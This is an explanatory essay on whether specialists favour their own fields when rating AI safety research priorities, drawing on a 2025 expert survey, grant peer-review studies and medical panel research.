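# Experts favoring their own specialties when ranking AI safety research priorities

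## The 2025 survey that raised the question, and the terms needed to discuss it

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, and the daily work differs greatly between its branches. Some researchers test whether a language model could help someone build a weapon, while others try to work out what a model is computing internally or protect the machines it runs on from thieves. Foundations and governments cannot fund all of this research, and few of them employ people who could judge every branch, so they ask specialists. In a priority survey, experts rate or rank research areas to help funders decide where to direct money and effort.

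The specialists usually work in the areas they rate. A respondent is an insider to an area they work in and an outsider to the others. For example, someone who works in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, is an insider to that area and an outsider to hardware security. If insiders rate their area higher than outsiders do, they may be promoting their own work, or they may know something the outsiders don't. A funder who sees only the final ranking can't tell which is true.

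### Who rated what

In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a policy research organization, published *Expert Survey*, which O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) describe as the first survey to rank a comprehensive list of technical safety topics by expert judgment. *Expert Survey* divided the field into 105 areas in 20 categories and asked respondents to rate two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), or to choose "don't know". The statement on importance was that solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions to use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that about $10 million in additional funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

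Each area's "promise score" is its mean importance rating multiplied by its mean tractability rating, with a maximum of 25. Multiplying the two lowers the score of any area that rates poorly on either measure. Access control and interface hardening, which means restricting who and what can reach the trained numbers that make up a model, tied for third on importance at 4.75 but ranked 44th on promise because its tractability rating was only 2.75.

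Respondents didn't have to compare areas with one another. Someone who thought ten areas would each reduce the risk of severe harm could give all ten a 5. The ranking comes entirely from comparing the areas' average ratings, which often come from different respondents.

O'Brien and colleagues drew their invitation list mainly from the literature. They had picked a few example papers for each area, and they invited each paper's first author, along with some co-authors and other researchers they found through further reading and recommendations. Someone who had written a well-known paper on debate, in which AI models argue against each other in front of a human judge, would therefore be asked to rate debate along with other areas. The team invited 470 people in December 2024 and another 45 in February 2025, when some categories still had few responses. Of the 515 people invited, 53 responded,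 about one in ten.

The 53 respondents each chose one or more categories that matched their expertise, then saw all the areas in those categories and were encouraged to skip unfamiliar ones. This produced 546 assessments of the 105 areas, or about ten per respondent and about five per area.

Choosing a category makes someone an insider to it by their own account, but not necessarily to each area inside it. The category on in-context learning, reasoning and scaling has seven areas, and a researcher who chose it might have published on one and only read about the other six. The survey didn't record which areas each person had worked on. The optional questionnaire at the end, which 43 people filled in, offered fields of expertise as broad as "Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence", and 84% of those who answered chose either that or computer science.

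The replies were also concentrated in some categories, although the team had spread its invitations roughly equally across all of them. As a result, 29 areas received two or fewer ratings on at least one of the two questions, so the team left them out of the ranking. These included every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. Because too few people rated these areas, their absence from the list of 76 ranked areas doesn't show that experts considered them unimportant.

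O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that respondents might favor the areas they worked in, and that they could not check for this because the survey was anonymous. They asked everybody to rate only areas within their expertise, hoping to make any such bias more uniform across areas. This would prevent one area from gaining on another only if every area's raters inflated their scores by the same amount. For a future edition, they propose either using a broader sample or asking respondents about their own areas, so that an analyst could take the answers into account.

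### How few people settle the order

The top area in the ranking is "emergence and task-specific scaling patterns", the attempt to forecast which new abilities AI models will acquire as they grow. It scored 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, which gives a promise score of 21.25. Three people rated its importance, and four rated its tractability.

If one of the three had answered 4, the importance mean would be 4.67, the promise score would be about 19.8, and the area would rank third. An answer of 3 would put it sixth. If that person had chosen "don't know", the area would have only two importance ratings, too few to meet the survey's cutoff for inclusion in the ranking.

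Much the same is true of other areas near the top. The table uses the published scores to show what would happen to each of the first six areas if one rater had scored its importance one point lower and everything else had stayed the same.

| Area | Importance raters | Promise score (place) | One importance rating a point lower (place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 3 | 21.25 (1st) | 19.83 (3rd) |
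| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 3 | 20.22 (2nd) | 18.78 (5th) |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4 | 20.19 (3rd) | 19.13 (joint 4th) |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents built on language models | 9 | 19.70 (4th) | 19.23 (4th) |
| Cyber-capability evaluations | 4 | 19.13 (5th) | 18.06 (joint 8th) |
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 16 | 18.59 (6th) | 18.33 (7th) |

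The drop equals the tractability mean divided by the number of importance raters. One changed answer lowers the score of the top area, which had three raters, by about 1.4 points, and that of the sixth area, which had sixteen, by about 0.3. The first and tenth areas are 3.25 points apart. Of the 76 ranked areas, 29 had three or four importance raters, including six of the top ten.

None of this makes the top area a bad choice. Three people who know a subject may all be right to give it a 5. But the survey came with advice about public money. IAPS's summary page, *Expert Survey*, urges Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation to consider funding the most promising areas directly, and describes evaluations of dangerous capabilities as having "strong expert consensus". In the full report, O'Brien and colleagues are more guarded and ask readers to treat the results as directional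 and as one piece of evidence among many.

Small panels are common in this kind of work, and a later exercise was even more sensitive to single answers. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 14 experts from industry, government and civil society at a workshop to rate the importance of security projects from 1 to 5. They converted the ratings to a much steeper scale, on which a 4 counted as 10 and a 5 as 100. The top project, a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI systems, averaged 46.89. At most 14 experts rated it, so one expert answering 4 instead of 5 would have lowered that average by at least 6.4 points and dropped the project to fifth place or lower. Gekker and colleagues list this sensitivity to individual judgments among their limitations.

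### What goes into a rating

It helps to split a rating into parts:

rating = merit of the area + rater severity + own-area effect (insiders only) + noise

The funder wants to know each research area's merit. For the importance question in the 2025 survey, merit is how much solving the area's problems would actually reduce the risk of severe harm. No one can look this up, so an analyst has to estimate it from ratings.

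Rater severity is a respondent's tendency to give low or high ratings to everything. It enters the sum as a minus for a harsh rater and a plus for a generous one. One person uses "strongly agree" for ordinary approval, while another saves it for a discovery that would change the field. A generous rater will give a 5 to his own area and a 5 to his neighbor's, so an analyst who looked only at the rating of his own area would mistake generosity for favoritism. Severity cancels out of a comparison between two areas when the same people rated both, but not when the raters differ.

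Both situations turn up in the 2025 data. All four areas under the general theory of deep learning, the mathematics of why large neural networks learn as well as they do, got importance means between 2 and 2.67 from three raters each, and three of them fill the last three places in the ranking. The theory may have little bearing on severe harm, or three strict people may have happened to choose that category, and the published averages fit either account. There is slightly more evidence about the top-ranked area, because its category also contains "limits of transformers", a theoretical study of what the standard design for language models can and cannot compute, which got a 2.33, also from three importance raters. The raters of the two areas were probably mostly the same people, and if so, a general tendency to give high scores does not explain the top-ranked area's 5.00.

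Noise is the part of a rating that would change if the same person took the survey again. It can come from a hurried reading of the description, a vague memory of a paper, or having to choose between 4 and 5 when the rater's actual view is 4.5. Expert judgment of research contains a lot of noise. In *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review*, Müller, Okasa and colleagues (2026) describe the low agreement between reviewers as well documented. Averaging over more raters reduces noise. If single ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the mean of three ratings has a standard error of about 0.58 points, and the mean of sixteen has one of 0.25.

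The own-area effect is the average difference between insiders' and outsiders' ratings of the same area, whatever its cause. It can be positive or negative. Unlike noise, it does not shrink when more insiders answer, because it consistently shifts their average in one direction. A survey of a thousand insiders and no outsiders would measure the sum of merit and own-area effect very precisely, but could not separate the two.

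### The effect and the bias

Own-area bias is the part of the own-area effect that the area's merit does not justify. The bias and the effect can differ because outsiders can also misjudge the area.

Suppose outsiders rate an area at 3.5 on average and insiders rate it at 4.5, with severity and noise averaged out. The own-area effect is one point, but the ratings alone can't show how much of it is bias. If the area's real merit is 3.5, the outsiders are right and the entire effect is bias. If its real merit is 4.5, the insiders are right, the outsiders undervalue the area through ignorance, and the bias is zero. If its real merit is 4.0, half the gap is bias and half is knowledge.

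Because the equation adds an extra term for insiders, it uses the outsiders' average as the zero point, and its "merit" is merit as outsiders see it. This convention lets an analyst measure the gap between the groups without first settling which group is closer to the truth. To infer the bias from the effect, the analyst needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as a record of how the research turned out.

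The 2025 survey does not allow even the first step, which is to subtract outsiders' ratings of an area from specialists' ratings. Respondents rated the categories they had chosen as their own, so most areas may have hardly any ratings from outsiders. The anonymous data also do not show which ratings those are.

### Where an own-area effect could come from

People usually suspect that experts favor their own specialties out of self-interest. A specialist whose area rises in a ranking may gain grants, staff or customers. Gekker and colleagues disclose such an interest unusually plainly. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems, and they disclose that the recommendations on testing standards and auditing protocols match what Irregular sells and could enlarge its market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND, the research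 institute that ran the exercise with Irregular, had independent reviewers check whether those interests had shaped the recommendations. The disclosure shows that a motive existed, but not whether it affected any rating.

*Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation* uses a common definition of a conflict of interest as a situation that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional judgment. It counts academic and personal interests as well as financial ones. For example, a researcher who has defended a method for ten years has a stake in its success even if no grant depends on it.

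Familiarity can affect how experts rank their own specialty even when they have no motive to favor it. People who work on a problem every day can picture in detail how it might cause a disaster and how another $10 million would help, while problems they don't work on stay abstract. But familiarity can also make them more critical, because they know in detail what has gone wrong with their own methods. Some grant reviewers are harsher on work close to their own.

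Years of work in a specialty give an insider both familiarity and better information, but the two are distinct. An insider may have read unpublished results, or tried an approach that still excites outsiders and seen it fail. When better information explains why the insider's rating differs from an outsider's, the insider's rating is closer to the truth, and it may be higher or lower.

The last possible explanation is that some people enter an area because they already think it is the most important one. A physicist who becomes convinced that AI systems will deceive their users, and leaves physics to study deception, will rate that area 5 for importance, but she would have given it the same rating the week before she changed jobs. Her work in the area did not produce the rating, and her reasons for moving may have been good or bad.

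Several of these causes can affect the same person. Each can produce the same gap between insiders' and outsiders' averages, so the size of the gap alone is not enough to identify the cause.

### Where to look for evidence

The 2025 survey cannot show an own-area effect, so most of the direct evidence has to come from settings where someone recorded who judged what. The largest is grant peer review, in which a funder sends research proposals to experts in the same or a similar field and uses their assessments to decide which to fund. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2018) estimates that funders use peer review to allocate more than 95% of academic medical research funding.

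Grant review resembles a priority survey in that it requires forecasting. Müller and colleagues point out that a grant reviewer has to predict what a project will achieve, whereas a journal reviewer judges finished work. But a grant reviewer reads one detailed proposal that names the applicants, while a survey respondent reads two or three sentences about a whole area. Funders also know who their reviewers are and can compare a reviewer's field with the proposal's, which isn't possible with the AI survey.

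Technology foresight, the organized attempt to anticipate which technologies will matter, often relies on Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk from AI.

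Saeri and colleagues argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits how far any panelist's private interests can influence the results. Anonymity frees panelists from having to agree with famous colleagues, and in a panel of 272, one person's interests have little effect on the aggregate. But neither protection removes the influence of an interest that many panelists share. Unless the organizers record each panelist's specialty with their answers, nobody can later separate the insiders from the outsiders. O'Brien and colleagues could not do so when they wrote their list of limitations.

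## The view that specialists overrate their own field

Governments had to choose between fields of research long before AI safety was one of them. In 1963 Alvin Weinberg, the nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, published an essay on how to make that choice. In *Criteria for scientific choice*, the version *Physics Today* printed the following year, Weinberg (1964) argued that science would eventually need more support than society could give it. Someone would then have to choose between fields such as high-energy physics and oceanography, which have little in common besides government funding.

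The essay divides the grounds for supporting a field into internal and external criteria. Internal criteria concern how well a field does its science: whether it is ripe for progress and whether its people are competent. External criteria concern why anyone should pursue this science rather than another, and they are whether the field serves a worthwhile technological goal, sheds light on neighboring sciences, and improves human life. Victor Weisskopf, who then ran the European particle physics laboratory CERN, disputed another part of the essay but accepted all three external criteria in a published exchange, *Two open letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964).

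Specialists are the best available judges of the internal criteria, but their specialty gives them much less of an advantage on the external ones, which Weinberg thought more important. A particle physicist can say whether particle physics is ripe for a discovery, but chemists know better whether its results have ever helped chemistry. Only someone who knows a fair amount about both particle physics and oceanography can say which deserves money more. Even an honest expert who knows one field intimately and the others by reputation is poorly placed to compare them.

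The 2025 AI safety survey had one question on tractability and one on importance. Tractability is close to ripeness, and people who work in an area should know about it. Importance depends on how AI systems might cause severe harm and on what other safeguards will exist by then, and specialists may know no more about either than anyone else. If the argument is right, funders should trust specialists' importance ratings less than their tractability ratings.

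Weinberg also graded five fields himself. He gave high-energy physics and crewed spaceflight low marks for their bearing on human life. He gave high marks to nuclear energy, the main business of his own laboratory, and recommended strong support for it. He may have been right about all three, and he knew more about reactors than almost anyone. But a reader in 1963 could not tell whether the high marks came from his knowledge of the field or his attachment to it. Using external criteria did not rule out bias, because he applied them himself.

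### Favoring friends and favoring a school of thought

In 1991 the sociologists Travis and Collins described a bias they had noticed while observing committees of the Science and Engineering Research Council, which then awarded British research grants. Members favored work that shared their own scientific outlook. Travis and Collins called this cognitive particularism, meaning favoritism toward one's own school of thought, regardless of who belongs to it. They argued that it was a more interesting problem than the personal favoritism people usually complain about in peer review, such as a reviewer approving a former student's work or a committee favoring its members' old universities.

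If reviewers favor their friends, some researchers gain funding at the expense of others who would have done similar work. This is unfair but, as Travis and Collins argued, has little effect on the overall direction of science. If reviewers favor their own school of thought, a bias known as cognitive particularism, funding shifts toward the approaches with the most reviewers behind them. A priority survey leaves hardly any room for favoring friends because it names no applicants, but respondents can still favor their own school of thought.

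Some committee members saw the problem themselves. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) reports that one member dismissed a set of referees' reports with the words "It's a club", and another asked for more reports because the original referees all "belonged to a mutual admiration society". These remarks show that experienced people believed cognitive particularism existed and tried to correct for it, but they don't show how large it was.

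Teplitskiy and colleagues tried to measure this tendency using the review files for 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal tells reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid, not whether it is new or important. The team scored each recommendation from 1 ("reject") to 4 ("accept") and measured how close each reviewer was to the manuscript's authors in a co-authorship network. A reviewer who had published with one of the authors was one step away, a co-author of a co-author was two steps away, and everyone farther away counted as three.

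Reviewers of the same manuscript scored it about 0.11 points higher for each step closer they were to its authors. The difference is clearer in rejections, with a modeled probability of 7.1% for former co-authors and 20.4% for the most distant reviewers. The effect was about twice as large when the team compared reviewers across different manuscripts, perhaps because closer reviewers tended to get better manuscripts. Comparing insiders' ratings of one area with outsiders' ratings of another could mislead an analyst of a priority survey in the same way.

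Friendship can explain only part of this. Reviewers two or three steps away from an author have little to gain from the author's success, yet those at two steps scored manuscripts about 0.09 points higher than those at three. That gap was not statistically distinguishable from the 0.14-point gap between one step and two. *PLOS ONE* also publishes any paper that meets its standard, so helping a friend doesn't take a place from a rival. Teplitskiy and colleagues prefer the explanation that people who publish in the same circles share methods and assumptions, and find work based on those assumptions sound. Neuroscientists disagree, for example, about whether studying single neurons can explain what networks of them do, and about how far findings in mice apply to people.

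They call their evidence for this explanation suggestive, and it supports no stronger claim. Their model adjusts for how prominent reviewers are but not for how harshly they score. Distance and the other reviewer characteristics together account for less than 1% of the variation in scores given to the same manuscript. Reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so most of their disagreement must have had other sources.

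### Doctors who perform a treatment and doctors who do not

Doctors who recommend one treatment over another judge a whole kind of work, as respondents to a priority survey do, whereas a journal reviewer judges particular people's work. Researchers can also easily find out which doctors perform a given treatment.

*Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists for treatment* (Fowler et al., 2000) reports a 1998 mail survey about prostate cancer, sent to random samples of American specialists. Replies came from 504 urologists, who treat the disease with surgery, and 559 radiation oncologists, who treat it with radiation. The response rates were 64% and 76%, high enough that the answers probably don't come only from enthusiasts. For men with a moderately aggressive tumor still confined to the prostate and a life expectancy of more than ten years, 93% of the urologists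 preferred surgery to remove the prostate, while 72% of the radiation oncologists considered surgery and external beam radiotherapy equivalent. Across most tumor grades and blood-test results, each group was significantly more likely to recommend its own treatment than the other one.

Most urologists ranked their own treatment first, whereas most radiation oncologists rated surgery and radiation as equal. Neither group favored watchful waiting, in which the doctor monitors the cancer and holds off on treatment, except for some men with very favorable tumors and less than ten years to live. Yet randomized trials had not proven at the time that surgery or radiation improved patients' outcomes, according to AHRQ's *Urologists and Radiation Oncologists Agree on Some Aspects of Prostate Cancer Treatment* (2000), a press release from the federal health research agency that sponsored the survey.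 A panel with equal numbers of urologists and radiation oncologists would have balanced surgery against radiation but still given watchful waiting little support. A survey of AI safety research priorities could likewise give little support to an area in which no respondent works.

Doctors seem to favor their own specialty's treatment even when advising real patients, whom they might think harder about than imaginary ones. When a urologist and a radiation oncologist each advised the same 108 men with localized prostate cancer, their recommendations matched for only 33 of them. Surgery made up 79% of the urologists' recommendations, and radiation 68% of the radiation oncologists'. Medical Xpress (2010) reported on an analysis of which specialists Medicare patients visited and which treatment they then received. The researchers concluded that specialists' preferences may be influencing treatment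 decisions.

Panels that draw up medical guidelines are closer still to priority surveys, because their members give numerical ratings. In the "appropriateness" method developed at RAND and UCLA, each panelist privately rates how appropriate a procedure is for many kinds of patient. The panel then discusses the ratings, and everyone rates again in private. Researchers can compare panelists within one panel or whole panels with different members. *Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compared an all-chiropractor panel with a panel of chiropractors and medical doctors, both rating spinal manipulation for low back pain.

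*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 such studies that compared individual participants within groups and 30 that compared whole groups. Practitioners who perform a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than other practitioners did. Specialty was the only participant characteristic with much general evidence of an effect. Comparisons between countries, for instance, showed no clear pattern.

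*Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) compared how vascular surgeons and other doctors on a nine-member panel rated surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. Across 782 kinds of case, the vascular surgeons' appropriateness ratings averaged 5.1 and the other doctors' averaged 4.5, on a scale that normally runs from 1 to 9. For 221 kinds of case, the panel also rated whether the operation was necessary, and the vascular surgeons' ratings averaged 6.8 and the other doctors' 5.8.

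Only nine people produced all the ratings behind those averages, so the 782 cases aren't 782 independent pieces of evidence. *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) criticizes much of the earlier panel research for ignoring this and so overstating the precision of its results. The panel also rated only one operation, so the gap could reflect some raters being harsher than others instead of an own-area effect.

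The experiment that Carpenter and colleagues analyzed meets both objections. Its 346 participants, in 20 groups in England, were 263 general practitioners and 83 mental health professionals. The organizers found the mental health professionals through a section of the psychiatrists' professional college and an association of behavioral and cognitive therapists, so many of them had a professional stake in cognitive behavioral therapy. All participants rated four treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain on a scale from 1 to 9. The table shows the difference between the two professions' ratings for chronic fatigue syndrome before any discussion, calculated from the published model's coefficients.

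| Treatment | Mental health professionals' ratings compared with general practitioners' |
|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioral therapy | 1.2 points higher |
| Behavioral therapy | 0.6 points higher |
| Brief psychodynamic therapy | 0.3 points lower |
| Antidepressants | 0.3 points lower |

The mental health professionals didn't score all four treatments higher, so they weren't merely generous raters. After participants saw their group's ratings, and in most groups discussed them, the mental health professionals moved slightly further in favor of cognitive behavioral therapy than the general practitioners did, so the gap between the professions grew a little. In earlier panels, including those of Coulter and colleagues and of Kahan and colleagues (1996), such gaps had mostly stayed about the same or narrowed between rounds.

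The panels differ too much from an AI survey for their numbers to apply directly, but they give a rough idea of scale. A gap of 0.6 to 1.2 points on a nine-point scale corresponds to 0.3 to 0.6 points on the five-point scale of the 2025 survey. For an area with three importance raters, the average would rise by about that much if one or two of them rated it a point higher.

### Income, familiarity and shared standards

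The prostate cancer survey can't isolate the effect of income. Income is an obvious possible explanation because many American urologists earn more when they operate more, but they also spent years learning to operate and work alongside others who did the same.

A survey of American doctors about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, comes a little closer. It asked when the examination is appropriate after a heart attack, and its organizers knew where the respondents worked. Doctors at health maintenance organizations, which typically receive a fixed sum per member and so gain nothing from an extra procedure, rated angiography as less appropriate than other doctors did. For uncomplicated cases, doctors whose hospitals offered bypass surgery and angioplasty, the treatments that often follow angiography, rated it as more appropriate than doctors elsewhere did.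 Both results fit a financial motive, but they fit equally well with doctors coming to see whatever their colleagues do as normal.

Hutchings and Raine report another pattern that self-interest would explain. When panels rated criteria for measuring a professional group's performance, members of that group were more critical of the criteria than others were. They had something to lose, though they may also have known better than anyone where the criteria would fail.

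The effect of familiarity is easier to see when the people compared share a specialty. In the angiography survey, cardiologists who performed invasive procedures rated the examination higher than cardiologists who didn't. An outlook shared by all cardiologists can't explain this difference, which leaves hands-on experience, the income that comes with it, or the beliefs that led some of them to take up invasive work. The English experiment weakly suggests that familiarity can raise ratings even when people aren't paid for the treatment. General practitioners rated brief psychodynamic therapy higher than the mental health professionals did, although neither group had much experience of delivering it. In recordings of the discussions, some general practitioners said they used its principles in their everyday practice.

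The best evidence on shared standards comes from the *PLOS ONE* reviewers, who had little to gain and were told not to judge importance. Standards can differ even more when reviewers are supposed to judge it. The sociologist Michèle Lamont studied panels that award grants in the social sciences and humanities. *Opening the Black Box of Peer Review*, an excerpt from her book published by HuffPost, describes little agreement across disciplines on what excellence means. One evaluator she interviewed liked a proposal about food, suspected that this was because it resonated with the evaluator's own life, and concluded that excellence is in some ways "what looks most like you".

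These causes call for different precautions. A funder can ask respondents to declare their financial interests, and anonymity makes it harder for them to win favor with their answers. Neither step corrects for respondents who sincerely believe that the most important problems in AI safety are the kind their own methods can solve.

### Whether the specialists could simply be right

Doctors may prefer the treatment they perform because they have seen how it turns out. A urologist who has followed hundreds of men after surgery has evidence that a radiation oncologist lacks. Most of these studies can't rule out this explanation because they have no independent measure of merit. Teplitskiy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether close reviewers overestimate a manuscript or distant ones underestimate it. When Fowler and colleagues sent out their questionnaire, no trial had settled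 which prostate treatment was better.

The objection is serious, but it assumes that specialists see the results they would need to judge their own field's value. A surgeon sees how his own patients fared, but not how they would have fared with radiation or no treatment. Because prostate cancer often grows slowly, most patients will seem to do well for years whatever their doctor does. The survey answers fit this explanation. Both specialties reported giving patients similar estimates of the risk of complications, which doctors can observe for themselves. They disagreed about which treatment was better, something neither could observe in the clinic. AI safety researchers get even less feedback on how important their work is. They can see whether a method works in an experiment, but not whether it will prevent a disaster that hasn't happened.

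The disagreement between the two specialties also suggests that most members of one overrated their own treatment. If surgery was better, most radiation oncologists did so by calling the treatments equivalent, and if the treatments were equivalent, most urologists did so by preferring surgery.

Specialists can also rank their own field too high without overrating it, if they underrate other fields. A radiation oncologist, for example, might judge radiation accurately but underrate surgery. If that is the problem, a funder does best to ask specialists about their own fields, which is roughly what the 2025 survey did. If specialists overrate their own field, the survey's respondents were the wrong people to ask. Finding out which is true requires a record of how the work turned out, such as the one Li (2017) used for grants from the U.S. National Institutes of Health.

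Researchers in the English program that supplied the data for Carpenter and colleagues had reviewed the published evidence on the four treatments, which provided an outside standard for the ratings. The 16 groups that met in person reached conclusions that agreed with that evidence in 51% of 192 scenarios. Groups made up only of general practitioners were more likely to agree with it than groups that also included mental health professionals. The general practitioners gave similar ratings in both kinds of group, so the difference probably came from the specialists' own ratings rather than from their influence on colleagues.

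This is the most direct evidence here that specialists can make a panel's judgments less accurate, but it comes from one set of conditions and treatments. Published research can also lag behind what practitioners know. And the specialists were not further from the evidence on every treatment. They were more skeptical than the general practitioners about antidepressants for chronic fatigue syndrome, which were commonly prescribed in Britain at the time with little research to support them.

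## The view that specialists judge their own field more harshly

Doctors tend to rate the treatments they perform above those they don't, but some grant reviewers give lower scores to research that resembles their own. The best evidence for this comes from *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), which reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school.

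### A grant competition with random assignment

The school wanted new ideas for research on a disease of the hormone system. In the first stage, individual researchers submitted proposals of about six pages, each presenting a hypothesis or an approach. The 12 winners received $2,500 each and a better chance in the second stage, which offered $1 million in seed grants. The call drew 150 proposals, 72 of them from inside the university.

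Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 evaluators from the university's faculty, in three groups of roughly equal size. The first group had published on the disease, the second had not but had written papers with someone who had, and the third had no connection to the disease. The evaluators had an average of 101 publications each. Each evaluator scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact on "disease care, patients, or research", which produced 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them, and applicants didn't know who the evaluators were.

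The organizers randomly divided the proposals into ten blocks of 15 and randomly assigned the blocks to evaluators. Ordinary funders try to send each proposal to someone who knows the subject, and reviewers can turn down work that doesn't interest them. If specialists then gave low scores, they could be harsh, or they could have received weaker proposals. With random assignment, close and distant evaluators read proposals of the same quality on average, so a gap between their scores has to come from the evaluators.

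### How the team measured distance and novelty

Librarians index medical papers with terms from a standard list, which had 26,579 entries in 2012. Boudreau and colleagues hired a librarian trained in this system to index the proposals, and each proposal received about 12 terms. They could then write a proposal as a long row of numbers, with a 1 for every term that applied to it and a 0 for every other term. The row for an evaluator held the number of that person's papers under each term. The closeness of the two rows is the cosine of the angle between them:

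closeness = (sum of proposal entry × evaluator entry over all terms) ÷ (length of proposal row × length of evaluator row)

The length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose a proposal has the terms insulin, exercise and adolescence, and an evaluator has written 30 papers on insulin, 10 on exercise and 40 on kidneys. The top of the fraction is 30 + 10 = 40. The bottom is √3 × √2,600, or about 88, so the closeness is 0.45. The closeness would be 0 for an evaluator who had written only about kidneys, and 1 for an evaluator who had written equally often on the proposal's three topics and on nothing else.

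The team ranked all the evaluator-proposal pairs from closest to most distant and used each pair's percentile as its intellectual distance, meaning how far the evaluator's published work is from the proposal.

Novelty depends only on the proposal, so it is the same for every evaluator. The team looked up each pair of a proposal's terms in PubMed, a database that held about 21 million articles, and calculated the share of pairs that no earlier article had combined. A proposal with 12 terms has 66 pairs. The team also converted this share into a percentile. A proposal can therefore be close to an evaluator's work and still be novel if it joins two topics the evaluator knows well but nobody has studied together.

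### How much lower the close evaluators scored

The main analysis splits each score in much the same way as one can split a rating in a priority survey:

score = proposal's own level + evaluator's own level + β × distance + noise

The proposal's level captures everything that affects all its evaluators' scores equally, including its merit. The evaluator's level captures how harshly that person scores in general. β then measures whether the same person scores proposals far from their own expertise higher than those close to it, compared with how other people scored those proposals.

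Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most distant evaluator would score a proposal 0.86 points higher than the closest one would, with a standard error of 0.33. The data are compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 1.5 points. In a simpler comparison, evaluators who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. A difference of 0.86 points would be equivalent to about 0.4 points on the five-point scale of the 2025 AI safety survey. That is about as large as the gaps between specialties on the medical panels, but in the opposite direction.

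Novel proposals also scored lower, with an estimated drop of 2.67 points from the least to the most novel. The drop came mainly from the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier working paper on the same experiment, estimates that a one standard deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's rank by about seven places out of 150.

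The novelty result is less secure than the one on distance, because nobody can assign novelty at random. The team could no longer subtract each proposal's level, since novelty is part of that level. Instead they controlled for the proposal's topics, its author's publication record, and features such as the number of figures and references. They had this information only for proposals from inside the university, which accounted for 689 of the scores. Without the controls, the drop was 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that if novel proposals were weaker in ways the controls capture, adding controls should have shrunk the estimate, but it generally made the estimate larger. They still could not rule out that very novel research has a lower expected payoff.

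When the experiment's team replaced the average of all evaluators' scores with the score of the single closest evaluator, proposals moved by 31.8 places on average. Replacing 14 scores with one would reshuffle the list whoever the remaining evaluator was, because differences between proposals explain only 26% of the variation in scores. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, picking one evaluator per proposal at random would move proposals by about 32 to 34 places. The observed shift is therefore about what noise alone would produce, and it doesn't show how far the experts' harshness changed the order.

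### Why closeness might lower a score

Boudreau and colleagues attribute the harshness to what experts notice. Applicants spell out a proposal's merits, but spotting its problems often takes inside knowledge. For example, only an insider might know that the new hormone test an applicant plans to use gives false readings in patients on a common drug. If most of the extra things an expert notices are faults, experts will give lower scores without meaning to. The team treats this as a case of bounded rationality, the idea that people judge with limited information and limited ability to process it.

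The researchers compared this explanation with two others, and the experiment's results fit neither. The first was that evaluators more distant from a topic know less about it and so make larger errors in both directions, which would spread out their scores without changing the average. In the experiment, the average changed with distance and the spread did not. The second was that distant evaluators cautiously mark down what they don't understand, but they gave the higher scores.

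The other alternative was self-interest. Wanting to promote their own field can't explain the result, because evaluators would then have scored proposals close to that field higher. Rivalry can explain it, since a researcher may not want a competitor to get money for work on the same problem, and a low score is an easy way to prevent that, especially an anonymous one.

The best argument against rivalry as the explanation is that scores rose steadily with distance across the whole range. A researcher's real competitors are the few people working on nearly the same problem, so rivalry should lower scores sharply for the closest pairs and change little elsewhere. Yet an evaluator at the 60th percentile of distance was somewhat harsher than one at the 80th, although neither was likely to be competing with the applicant. Rivalry could still produce this pattern if it faded gradually with distance,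 for example because neighboring fields draw on the same budgets, but it would have to affect even people with no publications on the disease.

When the team let the effect of distance vary from person to person, it averaged 1.48 points with a standard deviation of 0.61, which also implies that it was positive for about 99% of evaluators. If they were sabotaging rivals, the effect would probably vary more between them.

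Two further arguments are weaker. Boudreau and colleagues reasoned that a close proposal should threaten an evaluator most when it is also novel, and that junior and senior evaluators might feel threatened to different degrees. They found no significant sign of either effect. But these tests used only the 689 scores from inside the university, and their standard errors were large, at about 1.06 points for novelty and 0.74 for seniority, so they could have missed differences of more than a point.

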